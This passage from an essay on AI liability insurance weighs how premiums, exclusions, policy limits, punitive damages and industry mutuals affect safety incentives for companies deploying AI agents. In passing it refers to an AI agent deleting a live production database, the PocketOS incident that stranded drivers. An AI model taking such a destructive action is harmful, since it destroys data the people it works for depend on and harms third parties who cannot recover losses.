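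Whether insurance reduces harm probably depends on the type of failure. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that insurers may be able to model visible, frequent harms, such as crashes by self-driving cars. An agent that deletes a live table also leaves a record, and an inspector can identify an account-wide token almost as easily as an old steel tank. Insurers could reasonably charge more for such a token, although tokens are harder to track than tanks because a company can create a new token the day after an inspection. Insurers will find an agent's bad legal advice much harder to price, because it might go unnoticed for years.

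Both sides also support mandatory incident reporting. US federal law didn't require broad reporting of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure until Congress passed an act in 2022, and Schwarcz and Wolff think that waiting for insurers to collect the data wasted two decades.

Some insurers are leaving the market instead of setting standards. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. CSIS argues that many businesses effectively can't take on activities they can't insure. If so, exclusions might reduce harm by keeping agents out of use, but they would stop careful companies as well as careless ones. In the safeguard example, a company that kept using agents without cover would install the safeguard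 if it could afford its own losses, but the company with only $300,000 would not.

### No comparison of insured AI deployers

No published data from 2026 appear to show whether insured companies have fewer AI incidents than uninsured ones. Trout and colleagues report a fall in incidents per unit of use, but only for both groups combined. Simulations don't answer the question either, because the model in which premiums alone left tail loss unchanged didn't allow companies to respond to premiums.

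A simple comparison of insured and uninsured companies would be misleading even if the data existed, because a company that passes an insurer's audit was probably safer than average when it applied. A study would also need a large sample. If a safeguard halved the annual chance of a loss from 4% to 2%, the study would need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year at the usual 5% significance level. If the chance fell only to 3%, the study would need about 5,300 in each group.

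An insurer could run a better test by offering a larger discount for approval controls to a randomly chosen half of its customers. Breaches are more common than large losses, so researchers could get an answer sooner by counting unapproved deletions in the database hosts' records. They would have to count attempts per task and total deletions separately, in case the discount also led companies to use more agents.

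### Losses that premiums leave out

An insurer's discount reflects only the claims it expects to avoid. The safeguard in the example costs $12,000 and prevents a $1 million loss in 2% of years, so the discount can cover that cost only if the insurer expects to pay at least $600,000 of each loss. If only $300,000 of the harm leads to valid claims and the rest falls on people who can't sue, the discount is worth $6,000 and the company leaves the safeguard out.

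For example, if none of the drivers who arrived to collect their cars after the PocketOS deletion could make PocketOS pay, their wasted day would not affect its premium. The Institute for Law & AI notes that third parties who have no choice in the matter bear most of the risk from advanced AI. AI risk bonds with narrow triggers have a similar weakness.

Policy limits cause a similar problem for companies that can't pay losses above the limit. With a $500,000 limit, the safeguard reduces the fair premium by only $10,000. A wealthy company would still install it, because it would have to pay the other $500,000 itself, but a company with no other assets would not. Large gaps in coverage are common in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that policies cover only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach.

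The gap between the harm an AI causes and what its developer and insurer pay is greatest for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has $100 million in assets and insurance combined, and its AI has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the expected cost to the developer and its insurer is only $10,000. If the possible harm grew to $100 billion, their expected cost wouldn't change. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this argument about a developer whose system kills a million people. Once the damages exceed everything the company and its insurers can pay, the company has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller.

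Both Noema and Weil and colleagues recommend punitive damages as a remedy. A court could impose them after a smaller incident that might have become a catastrophe, while the developer can still pay. If such a near miss happened once every ten years on average, damages of $9.9 million each time would make up the missing $990,000 a year. The court would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that hadn't happened, which would be difficult. Weil and colleagues expect insurers to cover some of this liability, but the developer would have to pay where the law forbids such cover, as in New York.

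Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up a system of peer inspections and used a mutual to support it. Serious incidents declined sharply. Each member of the mutual had a reason to watch the others, because an accident at one plant could cost them all money. Government regulation also became stricter after the accident, so the decline can't be attributed to the mutual alone.

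Under US law, private insurance covers about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that. A similar arrangement for AI could compensate more victims, but its effect on safety would depend on what developers had to pay. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US government's backstop for terrorism insurance, which they describe as a straight subsidy, has created moral hazard. A free backstop for AI developers would have the same defect as Michigan's old tank fund, because careful developers would pay as much as careless ones.
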